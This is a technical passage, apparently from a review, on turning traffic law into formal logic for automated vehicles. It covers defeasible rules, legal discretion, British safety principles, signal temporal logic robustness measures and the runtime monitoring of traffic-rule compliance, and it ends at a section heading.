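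Alves and Schwammberger point out that a vehicle also needs a fallback for faulty infrastructure, such as a defective traffic light or a sign covered by graffiti, because otherwise it might wait forever.

Lawyers often handle exceptions by letting one rule override another, and defeasible logic does the same. A conclusion holds until a stronger rule defeats it, so an engineer can add an exception as a separate rule without rewriting the original. Prakken illustrates this with three Dutch rules. Drivers must keep to the rightmost lane, drivers in a motorway traffic jam need not, and road users must follow the instructions of an authorised official. The traffic-jam rule defeats the keep-right rule because it is more specific, and another article gives officials' instructions priority over both.

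Software can convert a set of prioritised rules into rules with explicit exceptions, such as "keep right unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an official directs otherwise". Prakken recommends this conversion for vehicles that do not reason about the law while driving. It lets an engineer link each behaviour to one complete rule instead of working out the priorities among several.

Bhuiyan applied defeasible logic to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, using a version that also represents obligations and permissions. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios to test whether the system could tell when overtaking was safe, and asked domain experts to interpret the simulations. Manas and Paschke note that the Queensland work covers only written norms and so leaves out driving customs that people learn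 from experience.

Defeasible logic makes exceptions easier to store and revise, but Prakken stresses that such a system can apply only the exceptions someone has programmed in. He also considers letting vehicles reason from past court decisions, but concludes that the relevant Dutch cases are too few and too inconsistent to provide reliable instructions.

Even so, Prakken concludes that engineers need a formal version of traffic law. He compares three ways to build a law-abiding vehicle: design it so that it cannot act unlawfully, let it reason about the law as it drives, or train it on many examples. A vehicle that reasons about the law needs formal rules to do so. In the other two cases, engineers need formal rules to check the design, because whether an action is lawful often depends on the priorities among several rules.

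### Discretion of police and courts

Some driving is illegal but socially acceptable. Prakken's examples are driving slightly too fast in a queue where everyone does the same, and passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming the other way. A police officer can overlook either violation, but the formula for the speed limit or the lane marking is still false.

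Courts also settle questions that the statute leaves open. In the Netherlands, the general priority rules conflicted with a rule that drivers performing special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, must give way to all other traffic. No written principle resolved the conflict until 2002, when the Supreme Court decided that the rule on special manoeuvres overrides the others. Before then, an engineer formalizing the statute would have had to guess which rule took precedence.

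Police and courts can still use their discretion afterwards when a rule is written as a formula, but the vehicle has to act first, and Prakken notes that people will often be unable to check or override its decision. If an engineer wants the vehicle to keep up with a speeding queue, the software needs a figure for how far above the limit it may go. The leniency an officer might show one driver then becomes a manufacturer's policy for every vehicle it sells, and a deliberate policy of speeding is harder to excuse than a momentary lapse. Supporters of precise rules can reply that the policy is at least visible and applies to everyone alike. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow the rules of the road, which they define to include informal expectations of reasonable driving as well as traffic laws.

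### Facts that sensors cannot supply

Formulas also depend on facts about other people. Dutch drivers must give way to people who have difficulty walking, and must not cut across a motorised funeral procession. Prakken notes that people recognise both easily, while a vehicle has to infer them from sensor data. Manas and Paschke accept this as a limit on formalization, because the monitor program that checks a trace against a formula can use only the data available to it.

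Intent is especially difficult to formalize because no sensor measures it. Rule R_I5 by Maierhofer and colleagues forbids the ego vehicle from moving into the rightmost lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter it from an access ramp. The formula tests "about to enter" by checking whether the other vehicle is on the main carriageway at some later point in the trace. That works for a recording, but a vehicle on the road has to predict what the other driver will do. The test also differs slightly from intent, because a driver who wants to merge but finds no gap and stops on the ramp does not satisfy it.

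The formula also sets no time limit on the ego vehicle's lane change. If the recording is long enough, moving into the right lane several minutes after the other vehicle has merged still breaks the rule.

Dagda and colleagues infer intent from camera images using a vision-language model, which gives yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a pedestrian intends to cross. The rule checker then treats these answers as facts. Someone standing at the kerb might be waiting for a gap in the traffic or for a bus. If the model wrongly classifies that person as not intending to cross, the checker does not apply the priority rule and records no breach.

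Human drivers cannot observe intent either, and courts judge them by what they should have expected. In one case that Prakken cites, a Dutch court remarked that cycling without lights is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. A vehicle could likewise act on probabilities. Mehdipour and colleagues describe Chance Constrained Temporal Logic, in which a condition needs to hold only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It represents uncertainty as normally distributed values in linear inequalities, which suits errors in a measured position better than uncertainty about a pedestrian's intent. The engineer has to choose the probability, which is another threshold that the law does not state.

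### Whether people can read the formulas

These omissions would matter less if reviewers could read a formula and see what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret temporal-logic specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone but the authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 STL specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they chose from three answers: the specification was valid, meaning every plan that satisfied it would win the game; it allowed a losing plan; or no plan could satisfy it.

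Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the test set were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

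Although capture the flag is not traffic law and the participants had little practice, a reviewer of a traffic formula has the similar task of finding the unwanted trajectories it allows. A reviewer who looks only for well-behaved trajectories would miss, for example, that the weakened German overtaking rule allows a vehicle never to merge back.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether practice with examples would help. They asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each for a similar game as "valid" or "invalid". One group only answered. The other two first had to draw plans that supported their answer, either three winning plans for "valid" or one losing plan for "invalid", and one of these groups was also told whether its plans satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and the three groups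 did not differ significantly. The result is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

Halder and colleagues reply that in engineering practice, experts write the specifications or software derives them from data, so untrained users would not have to write formulas. Someone still has to check them, though. Experts make mistakes too. Esterle and colleagues, for example, left brackets out of their formula for the ban on passing on the right. If a program derived the formula from data, a reader may be the first person to consider what it means. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people who already knew LTL and found common misunderstandings of operators such as "eventually" and "until". They warn that software will apply a misunderstood formula without any safeguard.

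Maierhofer and colleagues partly avoid the problem by giving lawyers a plain-language version of each rule, though someone must still check that the formula matches it. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) instead presents a system that translates a generated STL formula back into ordinary language, so that users can compare it with what they meant and correct it. This could expose a wrong operator or a missing condition. It may be less useful for catching unwanted behaviour that a correctly worded sentence still permits, since English versions did not significantly help participants in the study by Siu and colleagues.

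### What British regulators ask for

Britain's standard for automated vehicles is open-ended. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Secretary of State must first consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

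Under the Act, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, though the Act sets no numerical threshold. A single violated formula therefore does not show that a vehicle fails this test.

The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The first of the ten is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Others are that they should respond to hazards proactively, behave in a way other road users understand, and follow instructions from the emergency services. The draft sets the minimum standard as that of a careful and competent driver. The government considers this higher than the standard of an average driver, because some drivers are distracted, impaired or careless.

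An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of such a driver, and participants in public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, so the draft describes the standard through behaviour. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. It expects early deployments to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures would not exist when it decides whether to authorise a vehicle.

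Regulators also use human examiners as a reference point. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. None of the ten British principles requires formalized rules. A manufacturer could use formulas as evidence that a vehicle obeys traffic law, but they would be little help in showing whether other road users understand its behaviour.

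The UK government's consultation on safety principles for automated vehicles closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

### A monitor's verdict and a finding of fault

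A monitor's report that a formula is false does not establish that anyone is at fault. Prakken describes a Dutch driver who swerved into the left lane at night to avoid a deer and hit another car. A monitor that checked lane keeping and collisions would have reported two breaches, but the Dutch Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury instead of swerving.

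Fault can also depend on who was in control. Under the British Automated Vehicles Act, a person who can take over from a self-driving vehicle is its user-in-charge. After taking over, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of something the vehicle did while driving itself, unless their own conduct since then fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence. The ego vehicle's trace might show the same breach whether or not the user-in-charge committed an offence.

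A report of no violations does not rule out liability either. According to Prakken's account of Dutch civil law, the owner of a motor vehicle that collides with a pedestrian or cyclist must pay for the damage that person suffers unless the owner can prove force majeure, even if the driver broke no traffic rule. Courts rarely accept that defence, because they expect drivers to anticipate mistakes such as a cyclist failing to give way. If the other person is under 14, the defence succeeds only if the child acted with a recklessness close to intent. For these collisions, Prakken's account contradicts Rizaldi and Althoff's 2015 argument that a vehicle that provably keeps the rules cannot be responsible.

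A monitor's report is still useful evidence if the court separates the measurements from the interpretation. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, and the monitor reports a breach of the safe-distance rule because the gap was 9 metres and the rule required at least 11.14 metres. The vehicle measured the 9 metres, and the court can examine how accurate that measurement was. The 11.14 metres depends on a reaction time and two braking values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose, and the court is free to reject those values.

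## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

If the safe-distance rule requires a gap of 11.14 metres, a gap of 9 metres is 2.14 metres too short. A planner needs a number like this for every rule and every trajectory it evaluates. When a rule is written as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), that number is the formula's robustness, which is positive if a trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. Halder, Homburger and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization*, point out that software can derive the robustness function from the formula, so nobody has to design it by hand.

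### From predicates to whole formulas

In STL, every predicate has the form p ≥ 0, and its robustness is simply p, the margin by which it holds or fails. For a speed limit of 50 km/h, p is 50 minus the speed, so a car at 45 has a robustness of 5 and a car at 60 has −10. The rest of the calculation follows the structure of the formula, where ρ stands for robustness:

- Not φ: −ρ(φ), the same number with its sign changed.
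- φ and ψ: the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- φ or ψ: the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- Always φ: the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the time interval.
- Eventually φ: the largest value of ρ(φ) in the time interval.
- φ until ψ: for each moment at which ψ might end the wait, take the smallest of ρ(ψ) at that moment and ρ(φ) at every moment before it. The result is the largest of these values.

An implication a → b means "not a, or b", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(a) and ρ(b).

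Suppose the vehicle passing the broken-down car is inside its lane by 0.5, 0.2, −0.4, −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 metres at six successive samples, where negative values mean it is outside. The strict rule, "always in lane", has a robustness of −0.6, the worst of the six. The lenient rule lets the vehicle leave its lane as long as it returns, so its robustness at each sample is the best margin from then on. The overall robustness is the worst of these values, which is 0.5 because all six are 0.5. If the last two samples were −0.5 and −0.3 instead, the lenient rule would have a robustness of −0.3.

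### From robustness to cost

To turn robustness into a cost, Halder and colleagues keep only the negative part:

c = −min(0, ρ)

A robustness of −10 becomes a cost of 10, and any positive robustness becomes 0. The 2025 paper also describes a simpler option, c = −ρ, which still rewards a larger margin once the vehicle satisfies the rule. Under that cost, driving at 30 km/h in a 50 zone scores better than driving at 45, so the planner has to weigh the extra margin against progress. Keeping only the negative part removes this incentive to drive slowly, but also any reason to leave a buffer below the limit.

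The conversion works only if the sign of the robustness is reliable. A measure is sound if every trace with a robustness of zero or more satisfies the formula, so every violation has a positive cost. It is reverse sound if every trace with a negative robustness violates the formula, so every compliant drive has zero cost. The standard measure has both properties. However, soundness does not guarantee that the formula matches the law. Under the weakened German overtaking rule, for example, a vehicle that never merges back has zero cost.

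Censi and colleagues define a rule more broadly, as any function that gives each possible outcome a non-negative number, with zero meaning full compliance. Engineers can write this function by hand or learn it from data. Censi and colleagues advise designers to pay particular attention to what the vehicle should do when it has to break the rule. For collisions, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a vehicle that can't avoid hitting someone will slow down as much as possible.

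### A short breach and a long one

Soundness does not guarantee that the worse of two breaches gets the higher cost. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, and one car drives at 60 km/h for one second while another drives at 59 km/h for ten seconds. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin over time, so the one-second breach has a robustness of −10 and the ten-second breach has −9. Under the standard measure, the ten-second breach counts as milder because its peak speed is 1 km/h lower.

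Censi and colleagues give three ways to score violations of a speed limit. The simplest is 1 for any breach and 0 otherwise, which they consider of little practical use. For example, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. The second is the time spent above the limit, which gives 1 for the one-second breach and 10 for the ten-second one. The third multiplies that time by the peak excess, which gives 1 × 10 = 10 and 10 × 9 = 90 and reverses the standard measure's ranking.

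The product can exaggerate a violation, though. A car that drives at 51 km/h for nine seconds and then at 60 for one second scores 10 × 10 = 100, more than a car that drives at 59 for all ten seconds. Adding up the excess second by second gives 19 for the first car and 90 for the second. This sum also measures how much further a car travelled than it would have at the limit, which for 90 km/h-seconds is 25 metres.

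### Faults of the standard measure

Counting only the worst moment is also a problem for planners, because once the vehicle has reached its furthest point outside the lane, returning sooner does not improve the score. Trajectories a and b around the broken-down car go equally far over the lane boundary, so the standard measure gives them the same lane score, although only b returns to the lane.

The same happens when "and" joins several conditions. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. If five conditions all have a margin of −1, improving four of them leaves the score at −1. A learning algorithm that makes small changes and compares the scores would not detect this progress.

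Predicates also have different units. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, define the robustness of "cutting in" as a minimum over terms that include distances in metres and the other vehicle's heading in radians. If a car is half a metre over the line and points 3 degrees towards the ego vehicle's lane, its heading is only 0.05 radians, so the heading is the smaller number and determines the score. To make the terms comparable, they divide each quantity by a fixed range: 200 metres along the road, 20 metres across it and π radians for heading. The half-metre then becomes 0.025 and the heading 0.017. The engineer must also choose these ranges, and with these values a metre across the road counts ten times as much as a metre along it.

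Implications can produce stranger results. Take the safe-distance rule without its exception for cut-ins: if another vehicle is in the same lane and in front, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance. By Gressenbuch and Althoff's definitions, the margin for "in front" is the gap itself. The margin for "in the same lane" is how far a car would have to move sideways to leave the lane, about 2.8 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.75-metre lane. With a required gap of 11.14 metres, the scores in metres are:

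| Actual gap | Margin for "in the same lane" | Margin for "in front" | Margin for "safe distance" | Robustness of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 9 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5 | −6.1 | −2.8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1 | −10.1 | −1.0 |

Following at 1 metre scores better than following at 9 metres. Robustness depends on the easiest way to make the formula true, and at 1 metre the easiest way is to close the remaining gap, so that the other car is no longer in front. Normalizing does not help, since the 1-metre gap scores −0.005 and the 9-metre gap −0.011. A separate collision rule would discourage contact. An engineer could also avoid the problem by scoring only the "safe distance" margin whenever the two conditions hold.

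Some predicates have no natural margin. Maierhofer and colleagues' test for "in the same lane" gives only true or false. If software scores these as 1 and −1, steering slightly back towards the lane doesn't change the score until the answer flips. Gressenbuch and Althoff replaced this test with a sideways distance to give neural networks a sign that a driver was getting closer to a violation.

Minimum and maximum also make optimization harder. Many programs improve a trajectory by following the slope of the cost, but the slope of a minimum jumps whenever a different moment becomes the worst. Programs can instead represent the minimum and maximum with yes-or-no variables for the time steps, but the computing effort can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The planner by Halder and colleagues samples many trajectories and compares their costs, so it doesn't need slopes.

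No replacement for the minimum can fix everything. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a score for "and" cannot be sound, smooth and idempotent at once. Idempotent means that two conditions with the same margin have that margin together. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose one condition has a margin of exactly 0 and the other has a positive margin. By soundness, the joint score has to change sign when the zero margin does, so it must be 0 here, however large the positive margin is.
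2. The joint score therefore stays at 0 as one margin grows from 0 while the other stays at 0. Its slope in that direction is 0, and the same holds with the two conditions swapped.
3. If the score is smooth, zero slope in both directions means that raising both margins together from 0 to a tiny ε leaves the score at almost 0.
4. Idempotence requires the score to be ε, which is a contradiction.

They settle for a weaker form of smoothness, which allows kinks where two conditions tie for the worst margin.

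### Time robustness, smoothing and averaging

Time robustness measures how long a margin lasts instead of how large it is. In the version Halder and colleagues call left-time robustness, a predicate's score at a given moment is how long it will keep its current truth value, with a minus sign if it is false. The short speeding offence scores −1 second and the long one −10. But ten seconds at 51 km/h also scores −10, and so would ten seconds at 90.

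Smooth measures replace the minimum with a formula that has a slope everywhere. A common choice for values a₁ to aₘ is

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βaₘ))

where a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. This result is always somewhat too low. With β at 10 and 16 time steps, as in the experiments by Halder and colleagues, a vehicle that stays 0.2 metres inside its lane throughout scores −0.08, so it pays for a violation it did not commit.

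The matching formula for the maximum somewhat overestimates it, which is more dangerous because a broken rule can appear satisfied. If a rule requires at least one of two conditions and both fail by 0.05, the smooth score with β at 10 is +0.02 instead of −0.05. Halder and colleagues use a different smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one, so their version remains sound.

β can also decide which breach is worse. If the software samples the speed once a second, a β of 10 gives the one-second breach a cost of 10.0 and the ten-second breach 9.2. With a β of 1 the costs are 10.0 and 11.3, so a parameter that engineers may have picked to help the optimizer reverses the verdict.

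*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) replaces the minimum with averages. If any condition or moment fails, the score is the average of the margins, with satisfied terms counted as zero. If all of them hold, the score is a geometric mean, which also rises when any single margin improves. The score always has the same sign as the standard measure, so it is sound. Over a ten-second window sampled once a second, the speeding drives average −1 and −9, so the long breach now scores worse. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the method to continuous-time signals.

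Averaging also helps with the shadowing problem, because improving any failed condition raises the score. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) examines this property, called shadow-lifting, for robots that adjust their movements after each attempt according to an STL score. It lists three measures that have the property and three that lack it.

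The drawback appears when a formula combines different requirements. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one requirement fails by 100 and another holds by 0.1. With the settings they chose, an averaging measure called power-mean robustness gives −50, half the actual breach. The dilution gets worse as the formula grows. With nine satisfied requirements beside the failed one, the result is −10, so an engineer could make a breach look milder by adding conditions that are easy to meet.

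Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a measure that stays closer to the worst term by giving it more weight. For margins of −100 and 0.1, it gives about −83 with the weighting that Halder and colleagues use, so it reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it.

### Model predictive robustness

In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) change the predicates instead of the operators. They score a predicate by how likely it is to stay true or stay false over the next 1.5 seconds. Two cars in the same lane position get different scores if only one is drifting towards the line.

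To compute the score, their program generates 1,000 possible trajectories for the ego vehicle and combines them with the recorded movements of the other vehicles. It then finds the share P of predicted states in which the predicate keeps its current truth value, and rescales it:

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest shares in the data, and the result gets a minus sign if the predicate is currently false. For "in the same lane", P_min is 0.1935 and P_max is 0.9933. If the predicate is true now and remains true in 80% of the predicted states, its robustness is (0.8 − 0.1935) / (0.9933 − 0.1935), or about 0.76.

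This simulation would take too long to run while the car is driving, so Lin and colleagues trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate the result from the current positions, speeds and distances. Each predicate takes less than 5 milliseconds on average. They trained and tested the model on up to 12,500 data points per predicate from recorded German motorway traffic.

Every predicate becomes a rescaled probability between −1 and 1, so values that were in metres or radians can be compared directly. The scores also spread over more of that interval. Gressenbuch and Althoff use a lateral range of 20 metres to allow for cars many lanes apart, so most of their values for "in the same lane" lie close to zero. In a sample of 1,000 data points, these values covered 0.47 of a possible 2.0, while the model predictive values covered 1.96.

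Lin and colleagues added the robustness of three German traffic rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed, to a planner's cost function and tested the planner in 100 motorway scenarios. With model predictive robustness, 88.23% of the planned trajectories scored better than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% with the older distance-based scores. But in each case the plans and the human driving were scored with the same measure the planner used, so the two percentages do not show which planner followed the rules better. In an example scenario, the planner with the older scores braked harder.

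Lin and colleagues' score rises with the probability of satisfying the predicate. They list this property, monotonicity, as an advantage over the older scores. Their measure has it by definition, but whether it is the right property depends on the purpose. A breach that no sampled trajectory could end within 1.5 seconds gets the worst possible score, the same as a more severe breach that is equally inescapable. Lin and colleagues also keep the standard minimum and maximum for the operators, so a long breach can still score the same as a short one.

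The later planner in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses model predictive robustness to repair trajectories that break traffic rules.

### The space-left-time measure

Halder and colleagues combine severity and duration inside each predicate and keep the standard minimum and maximum everywhere else. Their space-left-time measure covers the time from a given moment to the end of the current breach. For each moment in the breach, it adds the size of the violation to a weight w times the share of the planning period that has passed since the start. The predicate's robustness is the negative of the largest sum. A predicate that holds gets a positive score in the same way.

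The weight w sets how much a breach's duration counts relative to its severity. Over a ten-second planning period, the one-second breach at 60 km/h has a cost of 10 + 0.1w, and the ten-second breach at 59 km/h has a cost of 9 + w. When w is 1, the short breach is slightly worse, at 10.1 against 10. When w is 15, the value Halder and colleagues use in their experiments, the long breach is much worse, at 24 against 11.5. The costs are equal when w is about 1.1.

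Keeping the standard "and" avoids the dilution that averaging causes, so a failure of 100 still counts as at least 100 when another requirement holds. But the measure has quirks of its own:

- It counts only the worst spell, so a car that leaves its lane for one second five times scores the same as a car that does so once.
- A peak late in a breach costs more than the same peak early on. With a w of 15, nine seconds at 51 km/h and then one at 60 costs 25, but in the opposite order it costs 16.
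- The units still matter. Halder and colleagues apply the same w to every predicate, so a breach that lasts the whole planning period adds the equivalent of 15 metres for a distance and 15 metres per second for a speed.

The planner rounds each rule's score into severity bands instead of adding the scores across rules. Halder and colleagues still set the bands' upper limits by hand.

They compared their measure with ten others, though not with model predictive robustness. To check whether the lane score distinguished different manoeuvres around the broken-down car, they drew 21 trajectories by hand at each of two moments, one before the ego vehicle left its lane and one after. At the later moment, the standard measure gave the same value to all 11 trajectories that turned back towards the lane. A time measure separated only the three that got fully back into it, and the smooth measure gave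 almost identical values to nine. Space-left-time, power-mean and a measure that averages the violations over time all separated the manoeuvres well.

They also used the measures to plan a left turn at a busy intersection, with an ambulance approaching from behind. Under the time measure, the vehicle moved aside for the ambulance, drove off the road and did not return. This measure assigns the same cost to all deviations of equal duration, however far the vehicle goes. With the other measures shown, the vehicle moved aside and came back.

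Computing time gives little reason to prefer one measure to another. Across 1,750 scenarios, scoring one trajectory on the lane rule took 0.87 microseconds with the standard measure and 1.64 with space-left-time. A complete planning step took 355 and 377 milliseconds, respectively.

The benchmark is good evidence against using severity or duration alone. It is weaker evidence for choosing space-left-time over the averaging measures, which passed the same test. The main argument against averaging is the −50 example, and an engineer could avoid that problem by averaging over time but not across requirements. Halder and colleagues did not compare the overall quality of the trajectories, because it depends heavily on the settings and rules.

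### Severity, duration or both

Every drive in the table breaks a speed limit of 50 km/h, but the limit does not rank them. The costs use the settings above and are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | 1 s at 60 km/h | 10 s at 59 km/h | 9 s at 51, then 1 s at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard robustness (peak excess) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Time robustness | 1 | 10 | 10 |
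| Smooth, β = 10 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Smooth, β = 1 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Average excess over 10 s | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Total excess over time | 10 | 90 | 19 |
| Duration × peak excess | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Space-left-time, w = 15 | 11.5 | 24 | 25 |

The appropriate score depends on why the rule exists. The maximum makes sense if the danger comes from one critical moment, as with the gap to the vehicle ahead. A sum suits danger that builds up over time, as when driving in the oncoming lane, where every second is another chance to meet a vehicle. Some rule sets leave the choice open. The driving benchmark ScenicRules, for example, has maximum and sum variants.

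The choice of measure matters most when an engineer accepts any drive whose cost is below a set tolerance. If the peak excess must stay below 9.5 km/h, only the car that spent ten seconds at 59 km/h passes. If the total excess must stay below 20, every car except that one passes.

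## Monitoring a drive and stepping in before a breach

A monitor can grade a finished recording, issue warnings during a drive, or stop a planned manoeuvre that would break a rule. All three uses can share the same formulas, but a recording covers the whole drive, while a monitor on the road has data only up to the present and must rely on predictions for the rest.

### How a monitor runs

At every time step, the monitor computes the predicates from a map and the tracked vehicles' positions, speeds and headings. In the motorway monitor by Maierhofer and colleagues, the part of the program that evaluates the formula then receives only true and false values.

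Monitoring the safe-distance rule, R_G1, takes little memory. For each other vehicle, the monitor stores whether it was cutting in at the previous step and when its last cut-in began. Apart from the outer "always", the formula refers only to the present and the past, so the monitor can give a final verdict on each step immediately.

Formulas about the future take longer to judge. Suppose a rule requires the ego vehicle to return to its lane within ten seconds of leaving it, and the vehicle pulls out around a broken-down car at second 4. It has until second 14 to return, so the monitor can't yet report either a breach or compliance. The monitor can track the time left by rewriting the formula as time passes. After one second outside the lane, "return within ten seconds" becomes "return within nine". Mehdipour and colleagues describe a monitor on an experimental vehicle that rewrites and simplifies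 metric temporal logic (MTL) formulas at each step.

If the vehicle is back in its lane at second 11, this requirement is met, but the whole rule remains undecided because the vehicle may leave its lane again. If it is still outside the lane after second 14, the rule is false for the rest of the drive.

Without the ten-second limit, a monitor could never determine during the drive whether the vehicle had obeyed or broken this rule. A vehicle outside its lane might still return, no matter how long it has been out, and after returning it might leave again. "Never collide" is easier to monitor because a single collision violates it, and "eventually arrive" is confirmed on arrival. A time limit makes a rule precise and also lets the monitor detect a breach before the trip ends.

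Most monitors for linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas use an automaton, a diagram of states in which the current state records everything about the past that still matters. The rule "slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement" can be monitored with three states: waiting, kept and broken.

### After the drive, during it and ahead of it

Offline monitoring checks a recording after the drive. It suits research and accident investigation, but Mehdipour and colleagues point out that the result may come too late for the vehicle to recover. Online monitoring checks the drive as it happens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, divide it into three kinds according to the data it uses:

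- Fact-based monitoring uses only past and present states. It has trouble telling whether a vehicle that moves right is changing lanes or starting to overtake on the right.
- Decision-based monitoring also uses the ego vehicle's planned manoeuvre, so it can flag some breaches before they happen.
- Prediction-based monitoring adds forecasts of what other road users will do. It gives the most warning, but its verdict can change whenever a forecast does.

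Forecasts of other vehicles usually assume that their drivers obey the law. Gressenbuch and Althoff wanted to anticipate when that assumption would fail, because once a car is seen running a red light, it is too late to avoid it. They trained neural networks to predict whether a vehicle would break a rule at each step of the next four seconds, based on the previous 1.6 seconds. The inputs included the robustness of each predicate.

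They compared this direct method with the more obvious one of predicting the vehicle's trajectory and then running a monitor on the prediction. The direct method did better on the safe-distance rule and equally well on the speed rule. Speeding was easy for both methods to predict, since a driver who is speeding now will usually still be speeding in four seconds. Unnecessary braking was much harder to predict. The direct method was better up to 2.4 seconds ahead and worse after that, and it missed most breaches more than about two seconds away. By definition, such braking has no visible cause, so there may be no pattern to learn.

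### What 2,500 recorded vehicles showed

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor offline on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each trajectory lasted several seconds. A vehicle counted as breaking a rule if it did so at any time step.

| Rule | Requirement | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2 | Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
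| R_G3 | Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| R_I1 | Do not stop | 100% |
| R_I2 | Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| R_I3 | Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| R_I4 | Leave an emergency lane in heavy traffic | 100% |
| All eight | | 36.56% |

The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% broke more than one. If tailgating and speeding were independent, about 8% of vehicles would have done both. This suggests that the breaches depended more on the surrounding traffic than on a small group of reckless drivers.

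The simplest explanation for the low scores is that drivers break the law. This is plausible for safe distance, because the chosen values are lenient and a more realistic reaction time would have produced more breaches.

But some of these drivers may have been overtaking normally. Under the formula, a car travelling at 36 metres per second (130 km/h) needs a gap of 32.7 metres when it approaches one travelling at 30, and it counts as in the same lane until its last corner has left. A driver who pulls out a little late briefly breaks R_G1, which is enough to count as a breach. Gressenbuch and Althoff later applied the same rule to the full highD collection of 110,000 trajectories and found a breach in 11.47% of time steps, which is consistent with many short breaches.

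The braking rule was stricter than the law supports. It subtracts the acceleration of the vehicle ahead from that of the ego vehicle and counts a breach if the result is below −2 m/s². If the vehicle ahead accelerates at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle slows at 0.6 m/s², the difference is −2.1 m/s², so this gentle braking counts as unnecessary. Gressenbuch and Althoff rewrote the rule to allow any braking gentler than 2 m/s². They then found breaches in only 0.02% of time steps, although part of the drop comes from counting time steps instead of vehicles.

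The parameters matter most for speed. For example, the field-of-view limit in R_G3 was 50 metres per second (180 km/h), so a car driving at 190 km/h breaks the rule even on a stretch with no posted speed limit.

The measured rate of speeding also depends on the sample. Gressenbuch and Althoff found speeding in 36.65% of time steps, yet only 22% of the vehicles in the earlier run ever broke the speed rule. Such a group could hardly spend 37% of its driving time speeding, so the recordings or the limits assigned to them must have differed. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many Germans speed.

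Whether a monitor reports a violation can depend on the following distance it requires. Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged a car that followed another at 8.12 metres while travelling at 70 km/h, because Chinese motorway law requires at least 50 metres. If both cars were travelling at the same speed, the German formula with its published parameters would require only 6.8 metres, so the car would comply.

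### Perfect scores on situations that never arose

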